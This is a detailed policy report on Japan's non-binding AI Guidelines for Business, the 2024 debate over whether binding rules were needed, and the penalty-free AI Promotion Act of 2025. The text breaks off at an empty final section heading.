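# Japan's 2024 AI Guidelines for Business: soft law versus binding rules

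## The April 2024 guidelines and how non-binding rules work in Japan

The AI Guidelines for Business (AI事業者ガイドライン) are Japan's general official guidance on how companies should manage the risks of artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued version 1.0 on 19 April 2024 together with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), and the two have revised it three times since. The guidelines cover firms that develop AI, build it into products or use it at work. They have no legal force, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law or being fined. People in Japan have disputed whether this is enough since the guidelines were issued, especially for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, whose misuse or malfunction could cause severe harm. Parliament passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025 without penalties, but a proposed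 amendment, outlined on 27 November 2026, would add them.

### Four terms

Guidelines of this kind are soft law, meaning official rules that state what the authorities expect but are not enforceable in themselves. Soft law depends on voluntary compliance, social norms and concern for reputation, according to a commentary on Japan's approach by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Hard law consists of binding statutory rules, usually backed by orders or penalties.

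Administrative guidance is separate from guidelines, which are addressed to everyone. It is a request or advice from a Japanese ministry, usually to one company about its conduct, and the company may lawfully decline it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 limits these requests to matters within the ministry's remit and bars officials from treating a company worse for refusing. For example, a ministry concerned about a chatbot could cite the guidelines in a request to the firm that runs it, but the firm could still refuse.

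The policy idea behind this approach is agile governance, in which officials and companies set goals and revise the means in repeated cycles instead of fixing detailed rules in advance. In the ministries' model, each cycle moves from an analysis of risks and circumstances through goal setting, system design and operation to an evaluation. The ministries recommend the cycle to each firm for its internal management and also apply it to the guidelines, which they call a "living document".

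### From three guidelines to one

Japan had guidance of this type before ChatGPT. MIC published guidelines on AI research and development in 2017 and on the use of AI in 2019, and METI published governance guidelines, most recently in 2022. On 26 May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory panel under Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo, issued a provisional paper that raised the need to revise these guidelines in view of generative AI. The paper also called for "guardrails" alongside promoting AI, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* by the METI official Iino (2024). In response, the ministries merged the three documents into one.

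METI hired Boston Consulting Group to run its side of the drafting. The firm's final report, *令和 5年度 デジタル取引環境整備事業* (2024), lists the 18 members of the expert group, who came from universities, law firms, AI companies and two consumer organisations. A smaller working group handled the detail, and eight of its eleven members were lawyers. The draft was open for public comment from 20 January to 19 February 2024, according to METI's announcement, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). The two ministries' panels met jointly on 14 March to discuss the result, and the ministries published the guidelines five weeks later.

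### What the guidelines contain

The main text explains why a company should act and what it should do. A separate annex explains how to do it, with sample cases, descriptions of real companies' arrangements, checklists, and worksheets that a company can adapt.

The ministries sort businesses into three roles. A developer builds AI models and systems, work that includes data collection, training and testing. A provider puts an AI system into an application, product or service and supplies it to others. A business user uses AI in its own business. Government bodies count as businesses for this purpose, but private individuals and those who only supply data fall outside these roles. One firm can hold more than one role.

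The ten common principles that apply across the roles are human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The wording varies in strength. In the November 2024 edition, MIC and METI's *AI 事業者ガイドライン（第 1.01 版）* (2024), firms "should" respect human rights and avoid harm to life, body and property. Working to remove unfair bias is "important". For fair competition and innovation, the ministries only "expect" firms to make an effort. The text is also qualified throughout. Firms inform those affected "within a reasonable range", and all of the work takes account of each firm's resources. An inspector would therefore have trouble identifying a breach, which matters little while nobody enforces the guidelines but would matter a good deal if the text were copied into a statute.

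The ministries also want firms to take a risk-based approach, in which a firm estimates how serious a harm could be and how likely it is, then chooses precautions to match. They warn that too little care can provoke a backlash that stops the use of AI, while too much can mean losing its benefits.

The guidelines have an additional section for the most capable systems, based on the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 countries launched this process under Japan's presidency, after their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, to work out international rules for generative AI. That October, their leaders endorsed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In December, their ministers adopted a wider framework with twelve guiding principles for everyone who deals with such systems. Both the code and the framework are voluntary. The guidelines use the G7's definition of advanced AI systems, which covers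 the most advanced systems, including cutting-edge foundation models and generative AI, but sets no threshold of computing power or measured ability. Developers of these systems "should comply" with the principles and the code, wording that is among the firmest in the document but is not binding. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）概要* (2025) also mentions a framework, in place since February 2025, through which companies can voluntarily report how they follow the code.

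### One model, two companies

Suppose that company A trains a frontier model, and that company B, an insurer, uses the model to run a chatbot for its customers.

A is a developer of an advanced system. It should handle personal information and copyrighted works in its training data lawfully, check the data for bias, design the model to cope with conditions nobody planned for, and write clear guidance on safe use. The Hiroshima provisions add the heavier items:

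- testing inside and outside the company before release, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- monitoring for misuse and vulnerabilities after release
- public reports on what the model can and cannot do
- work towards sharing information on incidents with government, researchers and other developers
- security against insiders as well as outside attackers
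- watermarks or similar marks on generated content, where this is technically feasible

A developer should also document its development work so that a third party could check it as far as possible, but it does not have to publish all of these records.

B is a provider. It should keep the chatbot within the uses that A intended and check whether its own setting differs from the one A had in mind. It should guard against harmful answers, protect customers' data, and publish terms of service and a privacy policy. It should also tell customers that they are dealing with an AI and what they can sensibly use it for. After launch, B should periodically check that people are using the chatbot for its proper purpose. If B also fine-tunes the model, training it further for its own needs, it becomes a developer as well. The lawyer Minoda explains in *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）のポイント* that the ministries settled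 this point in the 2026 edition.

If neither company does any of this, the guidelines give no official the power to inspect them, order them to comply or fine them. The ministries warn that a firm may lose business and struggle to maintain its value if society judges its efforts inadequate. Other laws still apply. If B's chatbot leaks customer records, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information covers the leak. But if A releases its model with no safety testing and publishes nothing about its limits, and no statute covers that conduct, the state can only ask A to follow the guidelines.

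### Indirect legal effects

Lawyers advise their clients not to dismiss the guidelines just because they are non-binding. A non-binding text can still acquire legal weight in other ways, some better established than others.

A contract is the surest way to make the guidelines binding. A firm that promises in a contract to follow them has a legal duty to the other party to do so, as with any other contractual promise, but it is much less clear how often firms make such promises. The ministries advise firms to settle by contract who is responsible for what. METI also published a checklist for AI contracts on 18 February 2025, as announced in the minutes of its expert group, *第 5回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025). The checklist has six points on what a customer puts into an AI service and six on what comes out, according to the METI official Nagano in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*.

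Public funding can have a similar effect. Baker McKenzie gives the example of the agriculture ministry's guidelines on contracts for AI and data, which are separate from the AI Guidelines for Business. When farmers or cooperatives buy smart farming equipment with a government subsidy, their service contracts must comply with the ministry's guidelines. The firm claims less about Japan's AI guidance in general, arguing only that those who disregard it may lose funding, partners or market opportunities.

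Procurement is an even weaker way to get companies to follow the AI Guidelines for Business. A public body could require its suppliers to follow them, but METI's experts mostly had other concerns when they discussed public bodies in December 2024. METI's *第四回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2024) shows that local governments often complained that the guidelines were hard for them to use, and that there was a call for separate public-sector guidelines that would cover procurement. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services, has its own guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI.

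If an AI accident led to a dispute, a company's adherence to official guidance would also count in its directors' favour, according to Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026). The paper discusses a later guideline, which the government issued under the AI Promotion Act in December 2025, and cites no judgment. Its reasoning applies equally well to the 2024 guidelines, because a court deciding whether directors met their duties needs a standard for what a careful director would have done. The argument is not yet settled law. The ministries do seem to have considered litigation, since they advise firms to weigh how useful records would be as evidence in a damages claim when deciding which logs to keep and for how long.

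### How agile the revisions have been

Readers can check the claim that the guidelines are agile against the dates and drafts of their revisions. According to Nagano, METI revises the guidelines about once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule.

Version 1.01 came out on 22 November 2024. It kept the same structure and updated the references, including new ones to testing guides that Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had issued in September. AISI was founded in February 2024 to work on evaluating AI safety.

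According to METI's *第 6回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025), members of its expert group praised version 1.1, of 28 March 2025, for flexibly incorporating AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model draws on outside documents to answer a question. They also liked its division of risks into technical and social ones. The group had argued about the list of risks a month earlier, partly over whether the entries on elections and lost jobs were problems for the state that companies could not act on. One proposal was to rename "loss of employment" as "unemployment of workers" and to offer retraining as the remedy. Version 1.2 uses the new name and still lists harm to democracy. The experts' comments therefore appear to influence the text, though not always in the way the critics wanted.

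Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026. MIC had collected opinions for it in the second half of October 2025, according to its *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025). The new version added definitions of AI agents, which perceive their surroundings and act on their own towards a goal, and of "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles. Minoda lists the new risks as actions that no human intended, more openings for attack, machinery too complex to control easily, and malicious code. The suggested precautions include human judgement at suitable points and the fewest permissions that the task requires.

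This is quick for legislation but not especially quick for AI, and since version 1.1 the guidelines have been revised once a year, each March. Some of the text has also stayed the same because it is so general that it commits nobody to anything in particular, and so rarely needs revision. METI's *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an expert complained that the security passage went no further than "reasonable" measures by the technical standards of the day. Iino's slides show the same phrase in version 1.0. The expert wanted concrete steps such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed environment, because AI can go on executing tasks with no person involved.

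MIC was itself dissatisfied with the new material, according to *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), a report by the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. One of the ministry's papers described the treatment of agents and robots as basic. The drafters had attached it to existing passages on older kinds of AI, so it was not systematic. In August 2026 the ministries set up a working group of nine to review the annex's ten pages on risks. The group met on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October, and moved from a list of risks to a scheme for classifying them. The new version is due to be published in late March 2027.

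Outsiders have had little chance to judge that work. The working group's charter makes its papers public in principle, with exceptions at the chair's discretion, yet the secretariat withheld its explanatory papers from all three meetings. The minutes record that members held a discussion but not what they said. A paper on the review for MIC's own panel on 30 October was also restricted to members. There may be good reasons to keep unfinished drafts private, but the ministries gave none. This secrecy fits poorly with the ministries' own account that the guidelines' legitimacy comes from wide participation, and with the month of public comment on the first version.

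### How many firms use them

The best-documented users are large companies that followed METI's earlier guidelines, and Boston Consulting Group's report describes several. The electronics company NEC graded itself on a five-level scale against the 21 action targets in those guidelines. Panasonic based the first version of its internal ethics checklist on them. In January 2024, an association of digital health companies wrote its own guide for generative AI in healthcare, assuming the new guidelines would cover what all industries have in common. Firms can evidently turn soft law into working procedures, but these cases are weak evidence about ordinary companies because the ministries and their contractor chose organisations that were already active in AI governance.

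MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026) acknowledges that the growing length of the guidelines had become a concern by early 2026, particularly for small businesses and local governments that were only starting on AI governance. The ministries responded with a draft user's guide and a chatbot that answers questions about the text. They had also surveyed businesses, including on how much they use the guidelines. No figure with a sample size and a date was found for the share of firms that know or apply the guidelines, so it is hard to tell whether a company like NEC is typical.

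## The 2024 argument over guidance and legislation

When METI and MIC opened their draft guidelines for comment in January 2024, several large economies seemed close to adopting binding rules on AI. The European Union was preparing to pass its AI Act, and congressional leaders in the United States were working towards comprehensive legislation, according to Habuka (2025) in *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*. Habuka, a legal scholar and former METI official, is a leading advocate of agile governance. Over the following year, politicians, companies and interest groups argued about whether Japan also needed a law and, if so, which AI it should cover.

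### From a party proposal to a study group

In February 2024, a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's (LDP) AI project team published the firmest early proposal, an outline of a basic act on responsible AI. The government would have designated developers of frontier models, required them to test those models and report on their safety measures, and penalised those who failed to comply. The act would not have covered ordinary business users.

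In May, the AI Strategy Team took up part of this idea in a paper it presented to the AI Strategy Council, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). The team, a group of officials under the deputy chief cabinet secretary, Murai Hideki, had begun work in November 2023, after critics questioned whether voluntary discipline could reduce the risks enough. The paper kept soft law as the default but pointed out that the EU and the United States both placed some duties on the developers of very large general-purpose models. Japan had no comparable requirements, whereas the EU's extra duties applied to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and an American executive order required reports above 10^26.

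The team suggested "co-regulation", in which a statute would set out basic duties on managing risk and providing information, while AISI and companies would work out the details in guidelines and standards. The team did not commit to such a law. It advised against regulating low-risk developers, many of them start-ups and researchers. Council members broadly agreed, according to *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), and one blamed much of the disagreement on vagueness about which AI counted as high-risk.

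A new AI Policy Study Group (AI制度研究会) then took over the question, again with Matsuo as chair. Its 14 members included the head of AISI, several lawyers, a consumer adviser and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio opened the group's work on 2 August by giving it four principles: reconcile innovation with safety, keep the system flexible, follow international norms, and cover the government's purchase and use of AI (*AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨*, 2024).

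The group heard 15 witnesses in August and September, nine of them companies. No witness represented copyright holders, an omission that members of the public later criticised. The minutes of the two September hearings, *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) and *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), name the witnesses but not the members who questioned them.

### The case for guidance

In defence of the guidelines, the AI Strategy Team argued that AI changes faster than a law can be written and brought into force, and that detailed rules of conduct can block innovation. Furukawa Naohiro, a lawyer at the AI company ABEJA, told the 10 September hearing that nobody could agree on rules for large generative models because neither the criteria nor the content of such rules had settled. But one member had already suggested in August that a statute could leave technical matters to ordinances and standards and require a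 review every few years. The speed of AI is therefore a good argument against a detailed code, but a much weaker one against a short law with broad duties.

The defenders also held that companies know their systems best and have their own reasons to be careful. Fujimura Shuhei of the AI developer Preferred Networks said at the same hearing that the market eliminates bad AI because developers fear for their reputations and business customers avoid unethical services. Fujimura would legislate only where this mechanism fails. Furukawa added that risk depends on what a customer does with a model, which a general rule cannot anticipate. But companies' superior knowledge is also a reason to require them to share some of it. Kojima Haruki of Microsoft Japan told the 12 September hearing that model developers and application makers see different information and so need to exchange it. Concern for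 reputation also does little to restrain a firm that has no good reputation to protect.

The third premise was that existing law covers many of the harms. In their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the Council and the study group cited three criminal cases. One person had put celebrities' faces on pornographic videos, another had used generative AI to write a computer virus, and a third had used AI to invent a woman and cheat people out of money. Defamation, copyright, virus and fraud laws covered these cases. Eunice Huang of Google wanted the government to enforce such laws first and fill only the gaps. Furukawa thought Japan only looked unregulated, because ministries had not explained how their laws apply to AI.

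One study group member said in December that employers were using AI to screen job applicants without good evidence of its accuracy, and apparently without the right to an explanation and challenge that the OECD's AI principles call for. The member doubted that anyone was checking this practice, and wanted ministries to inspect current practice and enforce the law before deciding whether it had gaps, according to *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

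How many AI risks existing law covers depends on what counts as coverage, as the study group's table of risks and laws shows. In the draft, two risks had no applicable law: harmful interaction between people and AI, and loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. JEITA, the electronics industry association, supported relying on existing law but wanted any new statute to concentrate on these two. *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) records that an individual proposed listing the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention against the first risk, and that the secretariat agreed. That act sets out public policy on suicide and has no rules for chatbots. In the final table, loss of control is the only risk listed with no applicable law.

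Finally, the defenders argued against heavy rules because Japan was already behind. The study group cited a government white paper in which 9.1% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, against 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Among companies the figure was 46.8%, against 84.7% in the United States. Fujimura warned that a country that began with strict rules and loosened them later would never catch up. The study group feared that Japanese companies, which it described as unusually law-abiding, would respond to new rules by holding back more than necessary.

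Japan fell behind without any AI-specific law, so these figures do not show that regulation was to blame. Some people in the consultation thought the reason was distrust, and Kojima argued that guardrails allow people to use AI fully. Even the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation led by Mikitani Hiroshi, accepted part of this. Its *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2025) asked for rules that promote innovation, but also called better safety urgent because many companies were uneasy about using AI. JEITA objected on different grounds, commenting that the habits of Japanese companies are a poor basis for policy because much of the generative AI used in Japan is foreign.

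### The case for binding rules

The critics' simplest complaint was that companies faced no consequences for ignoring guidance. One member had explained the guidelines to foreign companies, which moved on to other subjects when they heard there was no penalty, according to the August minutes. The same member said that the major players did follow soft law. The member still wanted the state to be able to compel disclosure, and worried that conscientious firms would bear costs that others avoided. In September, another member said that soft law alone lacked force, and that ministries should monitor compliance and change the law where necessary.

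The New Economy association replied that penalties would discourage research and that statutory duties could be effective without them. The study group took a similar view. It reasoned that a law with penalties secures compliance more reliably but takes time to draft and may slow the industry. It said a law without penalties still exerts some discipline on companies in Japan and abroad, but offered no evidence of how much.

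Foreign developers were a harder problem. SoftBank warned that some might weigh the risk of a penalty against the profit and move into legal grey areas, at the expense of Japanese competitors. According to the consultation summary, the national association of consumer advisers also wanted the same rules for all. Fujimura had already argued at the September hearing that foreign companies would not realistically give Japan information bearing on national security, even if a Japanese statute required it. The AI Strategy Team had also conceded that enforcement online might be difficult.

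The study group decided that the system should cover foreign companies and suggested approaching them through their Japanese branches or representatives. This is sensible but does not fully answer SoftBank, because a company that would break a rule whenever the profit exceeded the fine has even less reason to obey a rule with no fine.

Critics also wanted a duty to disclose. NTT Data, an IT services company, supported a legal duty on developers to give providers certain information, because a provider cannot otherwise answer for its own product. Amazon and the software industry's BSA urged caution to protect trade secrets, according to the consultation summary. Furukawa objected that without agreed methods and test data, nobody can compare two companies' red-teaming results, so publishing them means little. A member replied that Japan should help to set international standards and prepare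 common test data. Fujimura said that start-ups could not afford heavy reporting duties, which is a stronger reason to limit such duties to large developers than to drop them.

The deepest disagreement was over irreversible harm. Nemoto of the telecoms company NTT proposed issuing guidelines first, then collecting cases of actual damage, and writing hard law only where those cases showed a need. This suits fraud or fake images, where many smaller cases give warning, but it is much less suitable for a risk whose first case could be a catastrophe. In August, a Council member had argued for a modest legal foundation in advance, so that Japan would not be too late if an unforeseen risk appeared. *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) records another member's warning in December that AI could change so much within three years that the law might not cover the risks. Opponents of early rules did not deny this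 possibility, but said that lawmakers could not yet tell what to regulate.

### Frontier risk and copyright

Microsoft made the clearest call at the hearings for binding rules on frontier models. Its representative, Kojima, proposed that developers of very high-risk models notify the government and that operators of computing infrastructure hold licences. An operator can see how much computing power a customer uses without looking inside the model, so it could check that the customer had notified the authorities. Kojima accepted that computing power might become a worse measure as small models improved, but preferred it for the time being because the EU and the United States used it. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, would have been one of the licensed operators checking on developers, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but does not refute it.

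The two Japanese AI developers opposed special rules for large models. Fujimura said data quality was starting to matter more than size, and Furukawa wanted rules only for particular uses. Huang thought AGI research was at an early stage and the first task was to measure what models can do. Sudo Osamu of Chuo University did not think generative AI had reached AGI, but told the same hearing that Japan had to start considering AGI because other governments and international bodies already were.

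The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, raised a separate concern about safety research. It pointed out that safety researchers sometimes have to build badly behaved models and attack existing ones, and asked the government not to let any regulation restrict legitimate work of this kind, including reverse engineering and the reporting of vulnerabilities. Its comments did not address whether frontier developers should have legal duties.

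Most of the public pressure was about something else. The consultation on the draft interim report, from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, drew 4,557 comments. Of these, 1,868 individuals sent 4,217, mainly about copyright, deepfakes, false information and regulation. Many wanted penalties, because they thought existing laws and guidelines had failed to stop these harms. The 38 organisations that commented mostly asked for limited investigations and internationally consistent rules, but several wanted more:

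- The newspaper publishers' association called for stronger copyright protection and a duty on AI companies to disclose their training data.
- The record industry association wanted developers to keep records of the works they train on, and wanted labels on AI-generated content.
- The anime and film association NAFCA asked for compulsory watermarks, and for the protection of people's voices against sexual or defamatory imitation.
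- The consumer advisers' association wanted faster action on false information.

People who choose to comment are not a representative sample, so the numbers are weak evidence of general opinion. Still, a law on frontier models would not have addressed most of these complaints. Conversely, a publisher could win full disclosure of training data without anyone testing whether the model helps to make a weapon.

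The study group's report left copyright to the ministries already dealing with it. It also left the use of AI for cyberattacks or for developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the responsible ministries for further consideration.

### The interim report

On 26 December 2024 the new prime minister, Ishiba Shigeru, received the draft and told ministers to prepare a bill. The study group and the Council adopted the final version on 4 February 2025. Its central test is that the state should in principle respect companies' autonomy and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to deal with the problem. Ministries should use existing statutes first. Any new rule should protect only interests that need protection, make clear what is allowed, and be workable for small firms.

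On this basis the group left safety practices mainly to companies, under official guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process. It recommended legislation for a central policy body, a national strategy and government inquiries into AI, including into serious incidents. It reasoned that inquiries cannot work unless companies in Japan and abroad supply information, so the state needed a legal basis for requesting it. The group did not recommend penalties. One member explained in December that penalties at this first stage would make everyone focus on the details of each duty, and that the government could consider a next step once the system was running. Matsuo rejected a simple choice between hard and soft law, and described the result as an unusually precise kind of hard law.

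The test has a serious gap, because the group did not explain how anyone would establish that voluntary effort had failed. It set no compliance level or deadline and named no body to make the judgement. Industry also noticed the gap. A financial data association asked the government to specify which problems companies could not be expected to solve themselves, and JEITA wanted it to state its reasons whenever it regulated. The secretariat told both that it would take note for future policy.

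The group also relied on opinion polls to show that the existing position was unsatisfactory. In a KPMG survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries, 13% of those in Japan thought that current rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and 77% thought that AI needed regulation, about the middle of the range. A separate survey of 4,000 people found that 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against criminal misuse. These figures support doing more than issuing guidelines, but they do not show whether people wanted penalties for developers, tougher action against fraudsters or simply better enforcement. A law that only lets officials ask for information might not have satisfied them.

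The group did not recommend the special duties for large-model developers that officials had considered in May. It observed that powerful models no longer always had to be large, and left open how to decide which models deserved closer control. On 20 January 2025, three days before the consultation closed, President Trump revoked the American executive order, which had been one foreign precedent for such duties.

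In response to the consultation, the group added transparency about training data to the subjects that the new guidelines should consider, and mentioned foreign rules on labelling AI content. The secretariat told the final meeting that the substance was the same, according to *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). A member speaking for business welcomed the balance. Another said that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation. The minister in charge, Kiuchi Minoru, closed the meeting by promising to aim for a bill in the session of parliament then under way.

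## The AI Promotion Act of 2025: a law without penalties

The cabinet approved the AI Promotion Act as a bill on 28 February 2025, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May. The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on a national AI plan and a headquarters took effect on 1 September. Most of the Act's 28 articles set tasks for the state. No article gives officials the power to inspect a company, order it to do anything or fine it.

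### Why the drafters wanted a statute

Officials had to explain to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills, why Japan needed a new law. Their case, in the Cabinet Office's *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), was largely about how the government was organised. Japan's basic law on science and innovation dealt only with research and development, and its basic law on digital society dealt only with the use of information technology. Neither law covered AI from basic research through to everyday use, and neither addressed national security. The drafters also wanted a central body with a statutory remit, to make clear who directed AI policy. Their model was a 2014 law on health and medical research. None of these reasons depended on the AI Guidelines for Business having failed.

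The drafters considered several kinds of misuse. A developer might train a model on virus-writing methods so that amateurs could produce malware, or knowingly train it on a pirate site. A fraudster might clone someone's voice, and an employee might enter customers' data into an AI service without knowing who would receive it. The drafters saw such harms as both a reason for safeguards and an obstacle to adoption. They cited a poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it felt more anxiety. The government's summary of the bill also listed public distrust alongside weak investment. Private AI investment in Japan was about $0.7 billion in 2023, twelfth in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States.

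In a November 2024 version of the explanation, the bill already consisted of principles, policy measures, a strategy and a headquarters. Officials had therefore started drafting a promotion law before the public consultation on the study group's report opened.

### The headquarters and the basic plan

The prime minister chairs the AI Strategy Headquarters, and every other minister belongs to it. The headquarters coordinates the ministries and drafts the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopts. It can request documents and explanations from public bodies. When it has a particular need, it can also ask private parties to cooperate, but the drafters intended this for hearings with outside experts, not investigations of companies.

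An expert panel, again led by Matsuo, advises the headquarters. According to the minutes, 16 members attended its first meeting on 19 September 2025, including the head of AISI and seven people from companies such as ABEJA and the AI developer Sakana AI.

The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. *日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers, 2026) lists the plan's four policies: faster adoption, stronger domestic development, leadership in AI governance, and changes to help society work alongside AI. The government intends to revise the plan every year for the time being. The plan commits ministries to action but cannot impose duties on companies.

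### The articles that matter to companies

Article 7 is the only provision that places a duty directly on businesses in general. It applies to anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who intends to use AI in business, so it covers all three roles in the 2024 guidelines. These businesses are to "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local AI policy. Citizens, universities and other research bodies only have to endeavor to cooperate.

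The drafters explained that businesses had a stronger duty because they connect research with society. They wanted companies to use AI actively so that others would see examples of its usefulness. Neither reason concerns safety. The wording of Article 7 may imply a duty to cooperate with a safety inquiry, but the drafters presented the article mainly as a way to spread the technology.

Article 13 requires the state to issue guidelines consistent with international norms. The drafters had the Hiroshima AI Process in mind. They told the Bureau that existing norms did not require countries to compel anyone, and that a guideline without coercive force was therefore acceptable. This accurately describes Japan's international commitments, but a voluntary code does not prevent a country from adopting stricter rules at home.

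The headquarters adopted the resulting guideline on 19 December 2025. It sets no absolute standard of proper conduct and expects each organisation to judge what its own role and uses of AI require. Its ten elements match the ten principles of the AI Guidelines for Business. White & Case, in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, set out four general policies that accompany them: assess risks, involve those affected, govern AI throughout its life cycle, and respond in an agile way. One Asia Lawyers describe five tasks for companies and research bodies:

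- run a system of AI governance that involves senior management
- explain, within reasonable limits, where training data and outputs come from, and tell users about the system's limits
- assess and counter the risk that criminals will misuse the AI, and work on watermarks or other ways to identify its output
- prepare a plan for keeping services running, or restoring them, after a failure
- keep talking to data owners about how their data is used, and, for the most influential developers, work towards sharing returns with them

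The last task partly addresses the copyright holders' complaints of 2024, but it calls only for effort. In June, Prime Minister Ishiba had called the planned document a guideline that AI developers and users should comply with. The final version is voluntary, as Clifford Chance also stresses. The AI Guidelines for Business remain in place as the more detailed manual.

Article 16, on investigation, requires the state to gather information on AI at home and abroad, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights and interests, and consider countermeasures. The state must then use the results to give companies and others guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". One Asia Lawyers point out that the article makes these duties mandatory rather than optional. The drafters expected surveys of developers and users, inquiries into individual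 cases, public warnings and reviews of existing rules.

The duty to analyse cases applies once harm has occurred. Officials can study a dangerous model earlier as part of their wider research, but the Act does not define a frontier model, require anyone to test one, or require developers to report incidents. The drafters wrote that they mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, but their definition covers all AI technology.

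Finally, Article 2 of the supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and other changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary, but sets no deadline. The drafters explained that the clause would apply when a hidden risk emerged or was expected to emerge, and that the response could include legislation. The government can therefore change the law before a disaster occurs, but the clause does not require it to act early.

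### What a company can refuse

Take company A, the frontier developer in the earlier example. Suppose that fraudsters have used its model and the Cabinet Office opens an inquiry under Article 16. Under this Act, A could do all of the following without facing a fine, an order or a ban:

- leave a questionnaire unanswered
- withhold its safety tests and its records of training data
- turn down an interview or a visit to its offices
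- reject advice to change the model or withdraw it
- disregard the Article 13 guideline

A would still have some obligation, because Article 7 requires it to cooperate. A flat refusal might therefore breach the Act, but it would carry no sanction. One Asia Lawyers conclude that a company that fails to cooperate may receive Article 16 guidance or advice, which it could also ignore.

Publicity is the most serious pressure available. One Asia Lawyers cites press reports that officials were considering publicly naming companies in some cases. The Act does not mention naming, so it would have to count as one of the "other necessary measures". Since officials may not punish a company for declining guidance, they could more easily defend warning the public about a harmful product than exposing a company to punish it for not responding.

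Other laws, including the one on personal data, still bind a company that refuses to cooperate under the new Act. *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* (Inoue and Kamata, 2025) notes that the Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI in June 2023 about transparency and safeguards. By July 2025 the Commission had issued no further public warning of this kind and taken no specific enforcement action. Given that record, the company would have no reason to expect the Commission to step in quickly.

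### The debate in the Diet

The lower house's cabinet committee approved the bill on 18 April 2025. The Liberal Democratic Party, Komeito, the Constitutional Democratic Party and Nippon Ishin voted for it, and the Communist Party and Reiwa voted against it, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). The full house passed it later that month. The upper house passed it by majority vote on 28 May, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025).

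The Communist Party's Shiokawa Tetsuya argued before the committee vote that Japan should prohibit the military use of AI. The bill gave grounds for this concern. Article 3 calls AI important for national security, and the drafters had described it as a technology that could serve both civilian and defence purposes. Adding fines for companies would not have met his objection.

On 8 April, the minister in charge told the lower house that the law would apply to foreign companies doing business with people or firms in Japan, for instance by developing or offering AI in Japanese. The answer clarified the government's intention, since the Act has no express clause on its reach abroad. It did not solve the problem that SoftBank had raised in the consultation, because a foreign developer covered by the law could ignore a request as freely as a Japanese one.

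In June, Kiuchi listed the main subjects of the debate for the AI Strategy Council. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) records them as human-centred AI, innovation policy, the use of AI by national and local government, training, and risks such as deepfakes and discrimination. The list did not include penalties, but both committees had attached supplementary resolutions dealing with companies that refuse to cooperate. Such resolutions have no legal force, but lawmakers use them to state what they expect of the government.

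In its resolution, the lower-house committee asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid demanding too much work or disclosure from companies. In the same item, it told the government to study effective measures against companies that ignored guidance on matters that could pose grave risks, and to act on the findings. On 27 May, the upper-house committee broadened this request by dropping the limit to grave risks and adding foreign companies. It also asked the government to collect information quickly from companies and users, and to set up ways to detect accidents, or signs of them, early.

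Both committees asked the government to review the Act constantly and to consider regulation in proportion to the danger if a new risk emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. They also called for research on AI alignment, which aims to keep AI systems acting in line with human ethics, values and goals, and for stronger action against deepfake pornography, especially of children. The upper house committee also raised concerns about jobs and the effects of data centres on local residents.

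Lawmakers passed the act without penalties but asked the government to prepare for companies that would not cooperate. The amendment outlined in November 2026 responds to that request.

### Supporters and critics

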